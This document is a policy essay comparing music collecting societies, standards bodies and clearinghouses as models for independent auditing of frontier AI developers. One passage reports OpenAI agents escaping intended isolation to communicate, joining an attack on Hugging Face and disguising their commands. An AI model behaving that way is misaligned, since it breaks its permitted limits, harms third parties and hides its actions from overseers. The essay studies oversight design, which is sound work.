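# Collecting Societies, Standards Bodies and Clearinghouses as Models for Independent Oversight of AI Companies

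## What problem would an oversight intermediary solve?

An intermediary is an organization that deals with companies on behalf of many parties who could not do so effectively one by one, as a trade union does for workers. An oversight intermediary for AI would inspect frontier developers on questions of safety and report what it found to customers, insurers, investors, legislators and the public. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The people who would receive the reports live with the consequences of these models but have little means of examining them.

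In other industries, collecting societies, standards bodies and clearinghouses have long stood between powerful companies and the people who deal with them, and all have found ways to obtain information that the companies would rather keep private. How useful their methods could be for AI oversight depends first on what information outsiders lack about AI companies.

### What outsiders cannot check

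Frontier developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document describing the tests the company ran, and some add longer reports on particular risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that such public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

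In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The company wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold for concern, which was the ability to stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the claim with access to unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that five employees had at first answered differently, as Anthropic had disclosed, and that the company had gone back to them. Only private correspondence revealed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which made the published sentence inaccurate. The questionnaire's lowest answer was also "unlikely", defined as a chance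 below 50 per cent, so an employee who saw a 40 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw none.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It relied heavily on outside evidence: its own tests, and months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. Public evidence can therefore settle some questions, but here it did so only after release, and a model that a company keeps for its own staff has no record of public use.

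Private access matters most where the company itself might mislead the auditor. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits by training neural networks to act as the auditor. The experiments varied how far each network could see into the model under examination, how many queries it could make and how large it was. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access when the task was to measure how differently small classifiers treated two groups of people. But deeper access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These classifiers were built for the experiment and are vastly smaller than a frontier model, so the finding gives reason to expect the same pattern in frontier models but doesn't prove it.

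Asking an AI company for information is not a reliable way to get it. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic in August 2026 about several cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not released the logs he asked for and had not fully answered most of his questions (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

### Why full publication is no answer

Much of what an outsider would want to see would lose its value or become dangerous if a law made developers publish it. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour, are a developer's main asset, and anyone with a copy can run the model and train away its safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets. Even the access that lets customers send a model questions can be misused. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which such access was enough to extract training data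 or train an imitation of the model.

Some safety documents are themselves hazardous. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold details of how they think someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because those details could help someone get around the safeguards.

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. Running the questions on a developer's model normally reveals them to the developer, which could then train the model to do well on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial at Google in which secure hardware hid the test questions from the company and the model's weights from the testers. The testers came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Its head, Miles Brundage, is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.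 Carly Tryens of AVERI called the arrangement a "middle ground between 'share everything' and 'share nothing'".

Publication also works only if readers can understand what is published. In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, found a way to exchange messages even though the company had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had to make sense of more than 70,000 messages and files. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, which a newspaper reader with the complete logs probably would not have noticed.

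Claims of secrecy can still be self-serving. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), what AI companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Outsiders have to take a company's word if it alone decides what stays hidden, but disclosing everything would harm the company and perhaps the public. An intermediary can read the secret material, keep it confidential, and report a conclusion.

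### Three institutions that stand in between

A café that plays recorded music cannot negotiate with every songwriter on its playlist. Instead, it pays a collecting society, an organization that licenses the rights of many authors or composers together and distributes the payments to them.

Someone buying a vacuum cleaner depends on a standards body, an organization in which interested parties agree on technical or management rules that others then adopt. Brundage used the example of a vacuum cleaner in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, telling Kahn (2026) that independent laboratories test components such as the batteries against safety standards to make sure the machine will not catch fire.

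Someone buying shares through a broker relies on a clearinghouse, a central body through which competing firms settle trades or share information under common rules. The clearinghouse stands between the buyer's broker and the seller's, so neither firm has to investigate the other before every trade.

Nobody has established that these bodies are good models for overseeing AI, and the literature on the question is thin. One of the nearest proposals, *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025), would have trusted intermediaries bargain with AI companies over data, chiefly so that writers, researchers and other producers of information get reasonable terms. Brundage and colleagues draw lessons about safety audits from other industries, but to show that companies can share secrets safely, they cite financial auditors,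 prospective buyers of a company, hired hackers who test its defences, and product-testing laboratories.

### Agents and auditors

A collecting society is an imperfect model for AI oversight because it is an agent for one side. Composers join it to get better terms than they could get alone, and no one expects it to give equal weight to the interests of a café that plays their music. A third-party auditor is an outside organization that uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against set criteria, and it must be neutral between the company and its critics.

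Some people and organizations that represent others have a legal right to information. Spain's Riders Law, which *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) discusses, requires companies to inform workers' representatives about the rules behind algorithms that influence working conditions. European Union law also recognizes data intermediaries, which help individuals control their data. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) classes them as fiduciaries, which must act in the best interests of the people they serve and may use the data they collect only for that service. In both arrangements, the intermediary gets access to information because it is loyal to the people it represents.

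An auditor, by contrast, gets access because it is impartial. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence, to disclose their financial relationships, and to observe a waiting period when staff move between the industry and auditing. They would also give the company a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. If the critics are wrong and the company's safeguards work, an auditor has to report that, whereas an agent for the critics could keep quiet and still be doing its job.

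An oversight intermediary would also need leverage. A collecting society has it because its members own something that businesses such as cafés want. An auditor has nothing an AI company needs except the ability to give a favourable opinion that others believe, and they will stop believing it if they suspect the auditor of taking sides. A body that drew its leverage from authors whose books the companies use for training might win access, but it would have a financial stake in every finding. An agent could instead negotiate access for a neutral auditor, but the auditor would then depend on the agent staying strong. Standards bodies and clearinghouses avoid this problem, but companies with an interest in the rules often help to write them, and a clearinghouse exists to serve the firms that trade through it.

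Much of the outside scrutiny of AI companies today comes from evaluators, organizations that test AI models with or without the wider access that an audit needs. OpenAI, for example, has outside experts try its models on real tasks from their fields and asks others to review its testing methods. Such tests can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not whether the company follows its own security rules. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model or an organization, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, as they define it, involves both. METR's check of the employee survey was verification on a small scale.

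### Three problems and five questions

Every body of this kind has to get information, find money without becoming dependent on whoever supplies it, and avoid capture.

Overseers struggle to get information when companies are free to refuse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. Funding is also awkward because the obvious source is the companies under examination. AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts free credits for using several of their models, according to MINT Research.

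An oversight body is captured when it drifts towards serving the companies it oversees, which can happen without bribery. Kahn notes that people qualified to audit AI often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, and an auditor who hopes for such an offer has a reason to be lenient. Evidence of close ties is easier to find than evidence of capture. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought existing evaluators were too closely tied to the leading AI companies, and that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models. Evaluators can be both well qualified and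 too close to the companies, so the rules around an overseer matter more than the reputation of its staff.

Those rules determine who chooses the overseer, who pays it, what it may see, who receives its findings, and who checks its work. The Hugging Face investigation provides a first set of answers to these questions.

Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic choose who carries out such reviews, and that experts see this as a threat to independence. Six companies will also choose the external auditors they have voluntarily pledged to the White House to hire by the end of December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, a stricter standard than most professional auditors follow.

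Wijk and colleagues had a detailed view in places but a narrow one overall. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They had seven agreed questions to answer, and their scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. Goyal and colleagues point out that Wijk's team also could not query the main model involved in the attack.

They reported to the public and were free to describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. They stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Anthropic had more power over METR's review of its risk report. It held a general veto on publication, which it did not use. An overseer that reports only to a government avoids a company's veto, but the public may still not learn what it finds. The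 Trump administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary framework for testing AI models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The overseer's own work also needs checking. Wijk and colleagues published an account of their methods and limitations, which lets readers judge the reasoning but not the material behind it. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of companies listed on American stock exchanges. It would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, the formal recognition that the auditor is competent and impartial. The government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards.

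## How do collecting societies gain access to the companies they license?

Collecting societies require businesses to provide information as a condition of getting a licence. Copyright law lets the owner of a song stop other people from performing or copying it, and a society gathers that right from thousands of owners. A business that wants to use music without risking a lawsuit buys a blanket licence, which covers every work the society represents for one fee or rate. The society needs facts about the business to work out the fee, and about what the business played to divide the money fairly among the society's members.

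How much a business has to disclose depends on how it pays. A café that pays according to its size has to disclose little more than how many people it can hold. A radio station that pays a share of its revenue has to report that revenue, and the society will usually want a right to inspect the accounts behind the figure. A streaming service has to report what it played and how often.

### Why owners pool their rights

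In *Contracting into Liability Rules* (1996), the legal scholar Robert Merges explained how such organizations arise. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to use a work needs the owner's consent and must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may use the work by paying a price set by someone other than the owner. Copyright mostly follows the property rule, which is impractical for a radio station that would need permission for hundreds of songs a day. Merges argued that owners and users who deal with each other constantly have good reason to set up an organization with standard prices. The owners keep their legal rights, but in practice they give up the power to refuse each request in return for a regular payment.

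Merges thought these private arrangements often worked better than compulsory licences, in which the legislature makes owners accept a price. People in the industry know what the works are worth and can change the terms faster than a legislature can when the market changes. In 1909 Congress set a royalty of two cents for each mechanical copy of a song, such as a piano roll, and the rate did not change until 1978.

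Other scholars have viewed compulsory licences more favourably. *The Winding Stream* (2010), a study of American royalties for digital performances, discusses Merges's work alongside the argument that a compulsory licence can help the two sides bargain, because it forces them to exchange information about how much they value the right. On either view, users negotiate because the law gives the owners a claim against them. If a society's members had no such claim, a company could refuse the society's request to see its accounts.

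### ASCAP and the court that sets its rates

Composers and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) in New York in 1914. Many restaurants and hotels saw no reason to pay it, since their customers bought food and not music. The composer Victor Herbert, one of the founders, sued a restaurant called Shanley's, and in 1917 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The court held that the restaurant played music to make a profit, even though it sold no tickets. ASCAP could now threaten legal action against any business that played its members' songs without a licence.

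Radio made the society much more powerful. Priest (2021) points out in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age* that if one organization held the rights to all the music that stations and nightclubs needed, they could not get licenses anywhere else, and gives this as the reason governments regulate music licensing so heavily. Some countries accept the concentration and regulate it. *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, discusses national laws that recognize collecting societies as natural monopolies.

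A dispute with the radio networks in 1941 showed the limits of ASCAP's power. ASCAP had asked the networks for much higher fees, and the broadcasters had responded by founding a rival society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI). For most of that year the networks played BMI's songs and tunes whose copyright had expired. Listeners tolerated this, and ASCAP eventually accepted lower rates than it had charged before the dispute.

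The US government had meanwhile sued both societies under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to fix prices. Each settled in 1941 by accepting a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that avoids a trial. ASCAP's decree let members license their songs directly and required the society to treat similar users alike. It also stopped the board from choosing its own successors and gave members a vote.

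A revised decree in 1950 added a way to settle disputes over price. ASCAP has to license anyone who applies, and the applicant may use the music while the two sides negotiate. If they cannot agree, a federal court in the Southern District of New York sets a reasonable fee, and ASCAP must show that its proposed fee is reasonable. A similar procedure has applied to BMI since 1994. Congress later changed how the court handles these cases, chiefly so that one judge would no longer hear all of a society's disputes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-651* accompanied that law.

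Both sides have to disclose internal records in these proceedings. When the internet radio company Pandora and ASCAP could not agree on a fee, Judge Denise Cote heard evidence about Pandora's business and about how publishers had negotiated with it. In 2014 she set the rate at 1.85 per cent of revenue, although ASCAP had wanted it to rise to 3 per cent. She also criticized coordination between ASCAP and two large publishers. The court could therefore learn things about ASCAP that its licensees could not have discovered themselves.

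### The Mechanical Licensing Collective

ASCAP licenses performances. Services such as Spotify, which let listeners choose what to hear, also owe songwriters and publishers a royalty for reproducing songs, called a mechanical royalty because it dates back to the piano roll. Compulsory licences for these reproductions historically covered one song at a time, as *Senate Report 115-339* explains. This worked poorly for services offering millions of songs whose owners were often hard to trace. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 created a blanket licence for digital services and put a single nonprofit in charge of it. In July 2019, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, designated the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) as that nonprofit.

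Under section 115(d) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, a music service applies for a licence by sending a notice to the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC). The licence takes effect unless the MLC rejects the notice within 30 days. The MLC can reject it only if the service or its paperwork fails to meet the legal requirements, or if the service has had a licence terminated in the previous three years. The MLC also cannot demand higher royalties, because the Copyright Royalty Judges, a panel of federal officials, set the rates where the industry has not agreed its own.

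In exchange for the licence, the service must report to the MLC every month. The report lists each recording and how many times the service streamed it. It must also cover songs that the service licenses directly from publishers, so the MLC receives data about music it does not license. Large services that rely entirely on private deals must file reports too.

To check the payments, the MLC can send an auditor to examine the service's books, records and data. The service must answer reasonable requests for information and make commercially reasonable efforts to provide relevant information that other companies hold. Before an audit starts, the MLC must notify the service and the Copyright Office, which publishes the notice. In February, the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, carried a notice of the MLC's plans to audit digital music services. After the examination,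 the auditor shows the service a draft report and lets it correct factual errors, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits of AI companies.

A service that fails to report or pay has 60 days to correct the failure after the MLC sends a notice of default. If it does not, its licence ends, and every stream it has not paid for becomes a potential copyright infringement. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes, so a service with a large catalogue has a strong reason to comply. A service that thinks the MLC wrongly terminated its licence can ask a federal court to decide the matter afresh.

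The MLC does use these powers. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, 11 companies, including the American broadcaster iHeartMedia, received default notices during the year and then fixed the problem. Two others, Napster and Music Health, did not, and lost their licences. As of March 2026, 63 services held a blanket licence. The threat of termination is probably less credible against the largest services, because cutting one of them off would hurt the songwriters The MLC works for, while cutting off a small service costs them little.

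### Who pays for the MLC and who runs it

The music services pay the MLC's costs through an annual levy, a compulsory charge on all companies in an industry to fund a common overseer. The statute calls this levy an administrative assessment. Songwriters and publishers receive their royalties without any deduction for the MLC's work. The Copyright Royalty Judges set the assessment in a separate proceeding, where they may not consider royalty rates.

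The eCFR's *Amount of assessments*, the federal regulation that fixes the charge, set the assessment at $39.05 million for 2024. It raises the amount each year by 3 per cent or by the growth in an official index of employment costs, whichever is less. Both increases since then have been at the 3 per cent limit, bringing the assessment to $40.222 million in 2025 and $41.428 million in 2026. The 2025 assessment was about 4 per cent of the $943.5 million in royalties that the MLC processed for that year's streaming.

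The services have a say in the total assessment. The Copyright Royalty Board (2023) took the current terms from an agreement between the MLC and the Digital Licensee Coordinator, a nonprofit that represents the services. The statute requires the judges to adopt such an agreement unless they find good cause to reject it. However, a single service cannot punish the MLC for an unwelcome audit by withholding its share, because failing to pay the assessment is grounds for losing the licence. By June 2026 the services had paid a quarter of a billion dollars towards setting up and running the MLC, according to *U.S. Copyright Office’s Redesignation of the MLC and DLC* (2026), published by their trade association, DIMA.

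Paying does not give the services a vote on the board. Its 14 voting members are ten representatives of music publishers and four songwriters. The Digital Licensee Coordinator holds one of three nonvoting seats. The services have equal representation only on a committee that advises on operations and technology. Congress thereby protected the MLC from control by the companies it collects from, but gave publishers a large majority over songwriters, the other group it collects for.

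### Who checks the collective

The law also provides for audits of the MLC itself. A copyright owner who suspects an error can audit it, alone or with others, and the MLC must hire an outside auditor every five years to examine its operations.

| Audit | How often | Who pays | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MLC audits a music service | At most once in three years | The MLC, or the service if it underpaid by 10 per cent or more | The MLC |
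| A copyright owner audits the MLC | At most once a year | The copyright owner | The copyright owner |
| An outside auditor examines the MLC's operations | Every five years | The MLC | The MLC's board, the Register of Copyrights and the public |

The right to audit the MLC is worth more to a large publisher than to a songwriter with a few hundred dollars at stake, because the copyright owner bears the cost even if the auditor finds an underpayment. Owners can share the cost, but someone has to organize them. The audit conducted every five years is more useful to small members because anyone can read the results. It covers how the MLC handles royalties, guards against fraud and waste, and protects confidential information.

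Every five years the Register also reviews whether the MLC should keep its designation. The first review began in January 2024 and ended in June 2026, when the Register continued the designation. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) received more than sixty comments, most of which strongly supported the existing arrangement. Music Business Worldwide's *US Register of Copyrights continues The MLC’s designation* reports that the Office also recommended better database tools, fuller disclosure of how well the MLC matches royalties to songs, and more openness about its investments. The next review should begin in January 2029, according to a press release from The MLC (2026).

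The Register has limited power over the MLC. According to The MLC's (2026) summary of the process, the Register cannot change the MLC's governance structure or the royalty rates, which are outside the scope of the review. Replacing the MLC would also be difficult. The statute requires a body backed by copyright owners who together hold the largest share of the market, so a challenger would have trouble qualifying without support from the biggest publishers.

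The Copyright Office can correct the MLC between reviews. American law lets songwriters and their heirs take back copyrights that they assigned to publishers decades earlier. The MLC's board, on which publishers hold ten of fourteen votes, had adopted a policy that favoured publishers. Under it, a former publisher could in some cases have kept receiving streaming royalties after losing the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) issued a rule that rejected the policy's legal reasoning and ordered the MLC to follow the rule in future payments and correct past ones.

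### The disputes with Spotify and Pandora

Regular reports let the MLC see quickly when a service changes how it pays. In March 2024 Spotify began to describe its $10.99-a-month subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks. Federal rules allow a service to attribute part of a bundle's revenue to the non-music product, which reduces the revenue used to calculate music royalties. The MLC sued in May, alleging that the change had cut the revenue on which Spotify based its royalties by almost 50 per cent (Burnson, Carman and Blumberg, 2024).

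The MLC had access to the exact figure for how much this had cost songwriters, but its confidentiality obligations barred it from disclosing it. To make its case publicly, it had to cite an estimate from the magazine *Billboard*, which put the loss at about $150 million for 2025, as Claims Journal (2025) explained. Confidentiality rules like these make companies more willing to share information, but they can prevent the people an intermediary serves from judging how much is at stake.

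In January 2025 Judge Analisa Torres dismissed the MLC's original claims. She held that the subscription was a bundle because the audiobooks had "more than token value". The MLC said in November that it would ask to appeal before the rest of the case was over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Royalty Collective to Seek Early Appeal in Spotify Bundling Suit* (2025). In an amended complaint, it also argues that even if the subscription is a bundle, Spotify calculated the royalties incorrectly, partly because of the value it gave to audiobooks.

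Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* reports that in the latest ruling, on 1 September 2026, Judge Torres refused the early appeal but let the new claims continue. She also rejected Spotify's defence that the MLC had unfairly singled it out while ignoring similar conduct by other services. She found that the law does not require the MLC to act against every service in the same way at the same time. This leaves the MLC free to choose its cases, as any overseer with limited money needs to do, but it also makes it harder for a company to challenge a choice made for bad reasons.

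The dispute with Pandora is about which kinds of listening the mechanical licence covers. Services that work like radio do not owe mechanical royalties, but "interactive" services do. The MLC argues that Pandora's free, advertising-funded service is interactive because it offers on-demand listening sessions and unlimited skips and replays (Music Business Worldwide, *The MLC and Pandora file competing summary judgment motions*). Pandora disagrees and has accused the MLC of "exploiting" and "abusing" its position (Complete Music Update, *Pandora accuses MLC of “abusing its position”*, 2026).

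In February 2026 the MLC and Pandora each asked the court in Nashville to rule in its favour without a trial. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the MLC asked the court to decide only whether Pandora is liable, which would leave the amount owed for later. The judge does not appear to have ruled yet.

Better access would not have prevented either lawsuit. The MLC and Spotify disagreed about how the rules applied to a subscription whose contents were public, and Pandora's skips and replays are visible to anyone who uses the service. An auditor can establish what a company did, but someone with authority has to decide whether the rules allowed it.

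### Royalties that nobody collects

A collecting society can also fail the people it represents, even when every company pays in full. It has to match each recording to the underlying song and then to everyone who owns a share of that song, and the information it needs is often incomplete. Before the MLC existed, streaming services held royalties whose owners they had not identified. In 2021, twenty-one services transferred this money to the MLC, for streaming as far back as 2007. The total was about $397 million after later adjustments. By June 2026 the MLC had paid out 59.6 per cent, leaving roughly $160 million unpaid.

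Some newer royalties also remain unpaid. As of March 2026 the MLC still held $477 million for streaming between 2021 and 2024, about 15 per cent of what it had collected for those years. For just over half of this money, it had not matched the recording to a registered song. Most of the rest was for songs in its database where no one had claimed the relevant share. Matching improves with time. The MLC initially matched 83.1 per cent of royalties for 2021 by value, and had matched 93.9 per cent by March 2026.

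The statute requires the MLC to hold unmatched royalties for at least three years and then distribute them to known copyright owners in proportion to their market share. The largest publishers will therefore get the largest payments, and publishers hold a majority on the board that decides how hard to look for the rightful owners. Congress tried to reduce this conflict of interest by giving songwriters half the seats on the committee that writes the distribution policy, and by requiring publishers to pass on at least half of the money to their writers. But the full board still has to approve the policy.

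So far there is little sign that the MLC has acted on this incentive. It has made no market-share distributions and does not plan to start before 2027, which gives owners more time to come forward. In 2025 it sought out more than 220 rights holders who had never registered and paid them nearly $4 million. But the incentive remains, and the board's handling of it will be easier to judge once the payments begin.

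### SGAE and the European directive

Spain's largest collecting society, the Sociedad General de Autores y Editores (SGAE), had much more serious problems. In July 2011 police searched its headquarters while investigating whether people in charge had diverted its money. A second scandal concerned a practice known as *la rueda* ("the wheel"). SGAE's rules allowed music on late-night television to earn large royalties even when hardly anyone was watching. Investigators suspected that a group of members had registered large amounts of cheap music, including slight rearrangements of old works, for channels to play in the small hours.

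The broadcasters had an interest in the scheme because their own publishing companies could belong to SGAE and take a share of the royalties, so part of what a channel paid for its licence could come back to it. The companies under licence could therefore benefit from the way the society divided the money without having to deny it information or bribe its staff.

The European Union adopted a directive on collective management in 2014, after years of complaints about late payments and poor management at several societies, most notoriously SGAE. The directive requires each society to hold a members' meeting at least once a year and its managers to declare conflicts of interest. Societies must pay rights holders within nine months of the end of the financial year in which they collected the royalties, unless there are objective reasons for delay, such as missing data. They must also publish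 an annual transparency report with audited accounts. Members can withdraw their rights, and a society can require no more than six months' notice, so they have a remedy even if they are outvoted.

The directive also requires businesses that use music to supply the relevant data they hold about that use to collecting societies, within a set time and in a set format. Across the EU, this duty now comes from legislation as well as from individual licences.

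These measures did not quickly end the problems in Spain, which adopted the directive only in 2018, two years after the deadline. In 2019 CISAC, the international network of collecting societies, excluded SGAE for a year because it had not carried out the reforms CISAC wanted. CISAC's members had an interest in those reforms because societies in other countries rely on SGAE to collect money in Spain for their composers.

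### What produced the access

ASCAP gained market power before the courts restricted how it could use it. The MLC has never had that kind of power. It cannot turn away a qualified service or set its own price, yet it receives detailed data every month and can audit companies far larger than itself. It has this access because a service that wants to offer almost any song needs the licence, and the law requires licensees to report their data and accept audits. A company that refuses loses its protection against infringement claims.

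Collecting societies need both copyright law and music that companies can't do without. In 1941 ASCAP had the law on its side, but the radio networks found other music to play and it had to back down. Without copyright law, a streaming service could need songs just as badly and still use them without telling anyone. An overseer of AI companies would have to find something the companies need as much as Spotify needs songs, or get a legislature to make access a condition of doing business.

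A licence of this type gives a collecting society access to only part of a company. The MLC's auditor can examine the records that determine whether a service has paid the right royalties, but has no general authority to investigate how the service treats its users or chooses what to recommend. The royalties at stake give the MLC a reason to demand access, but they also limit that access. Most of what an AI safety auditor would want to see, such as failed tests and security lapses, doesn't affect the size of any payment, so the law or contract that grants access would have to list it expressly.

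## How do standards bodies keep members from writing rules for their own benefit?

An auditor of an AI company needs rules for what to examine and what counts as passing. Standards bodies write such rules for boilers, electrical wiring and thousands of other products. They depend on manufacturers for help because the people who know most about a product usually work for the companies that make it. But a company can use a safety rule to keep a competitor out of the market, and companies that all dislike a strict rule can agree on a weak one.

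Control over the wording matters because many standards become compulsory in practice. Governments write them into building codes and safety laws, and insurers and large customers may refuse to deal with companies that do not meet them.

### How a committee reaches consensus

Many American standards bodies follow the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a nonprofit that accredits them. A committee sorts its members into interest groups, such as manufacturers, users and independent experts, and no group may dominate. For safety standards, each group may usually hold no more than a third of the seats.

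The committee publishes a draft, typically gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment, and must answer each objection with reasons. Members then vote. ANSI normally expects more than half of the committee to vote and at least two-thirds of those voting to approve, so one company cannot block a standard. Anyone directly affected by the standard can appeal if they think the committee broke its procedures.

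International bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) work through national delegations, and each participating country has one vote. This stops a country with a large industry from outvoting the rest, but a multinational company with offices in ten countries can still place employees in ten delegations.

### Writers, certifiers and accreditors

Separate organizations called certifiers, not ISO, inspect the companies that use ISO standards. A certifier reads a company's records, interviews its staff and decides whether to issue a certificate. Its contract with the company gives it access, and a company that refuses to show its evidence does not get the certificate. An accreditor then checks the certifier by reviewing its files and watching its auditors at work. Accreditors also review one another under international agreements.

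Anthropic went through this process in January 2025, when it obtained a certificate for the way it manages AI.

| Role | In Anthropic's case | What it examines | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC | Drafts and comments from its members | Membership fees and sales of standards |
| Certifier | Schellman | The company's records, staff and procedures | The company under audit |
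| Accreditor | ANSI National Accreditation Board | The certifier's files and auditors | The certifiers |

Separating rule-writing from certification means that the people who write a rule do not earn a fee each time a company passes, although some organizations, such as Underwriters Laboratories, have long done both jobs. It also means very little information reaches the public. The certifier sees internal records, the accreditor sees a sample of the certifier's files, and everyone else sees only a certificate showing its scope and expiry date.

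### The boiler code and the rival's device

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982, began with a question about a boiler part. The society (ASME) publishes a safety code that most American states had adopted. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel sold a version with a time delay, and in 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

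John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurer, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. Hardin helped word the letter. ASME's staff then forwarded it to him as chairman, and he wrote the answer, in which he warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer, which had gone out on ASME's letterhead, to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

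Hydrolevel complained, but ASME stood by the substance of the answer. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, did not vote on the complaint but helped word the reply. Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage and sued.

ASME argued that it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. The Supreme Court still held it liable under antitrust law, by six votes to three, because James and Hardin had acted with its apparent authority. Customers had trusted the letter because it came from ASME. The Court also reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse and that liability would give it a reason to do so.

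The abuse at ASME came through a request to interpret the code, not through the procedure for writing it. One officer could answer such a request without consulting the balanced committee. A body that issues interpretations therefore needs several people to review each answer, and it has to keep anyone with a financial interest out of both the drafting and the vote. It should also publish its answers, as ASME now does, so that competitors can challenge them. These precautions would matter a great deal in AI auditing, where a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" would need interpreting for almost every model.

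### The steel producers who packed a meeting

*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) involved the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1980 one of the association's expert panels approved a proposal to permit plastic conduit, or tubing, for electrical wires inside buildings. Steel producers stood to lose business. Safety was also a real concern, since burning plastic can give off toxic fumes.

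The proposal still needed a simple majority at the association's annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel interests to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against the proposal. Together they recruited 230 people. Allied's 155 recruits included employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. Organizers told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to direct their votes. The meeting rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390.

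Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, appealed to the association's board. The board let the vote stand because the steel producers had not broken the rules, although they had circumvented them. Indian Head then sued Allied, which relied on a legal doctrine that protects companies when they lobby the government. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the doctrine did not cover Allied's conduct because Allied had used decision-making power inside a private association whose members included companies with money at stake.

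Indian Head lost despite a balanced expert panel, an open vote and a right of appeal. The association had not controlled who could join shortly before a vote, and its board, when it decided the appeal, considered only whether the written rules had been followed. Members must now have belonged for at least 180 days before they can vote at such a meeting.

Antitrust law made both schemes expensive, but only years later and only because a competitor had lost money and could sue. If every frontier developer supported the same weak safety test, no competitor would have a reason to complain. Members of the public would find it much harder to sue, because antitrust law protects competition and has little to do with safety.

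### Europe's late AI standards

The European Union's AI Act gives standards unusual legal weight. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Euronews (2025), CEN-CENELEC consists of 34 national standards bodies. The work went to a joint committee, JTC 21.

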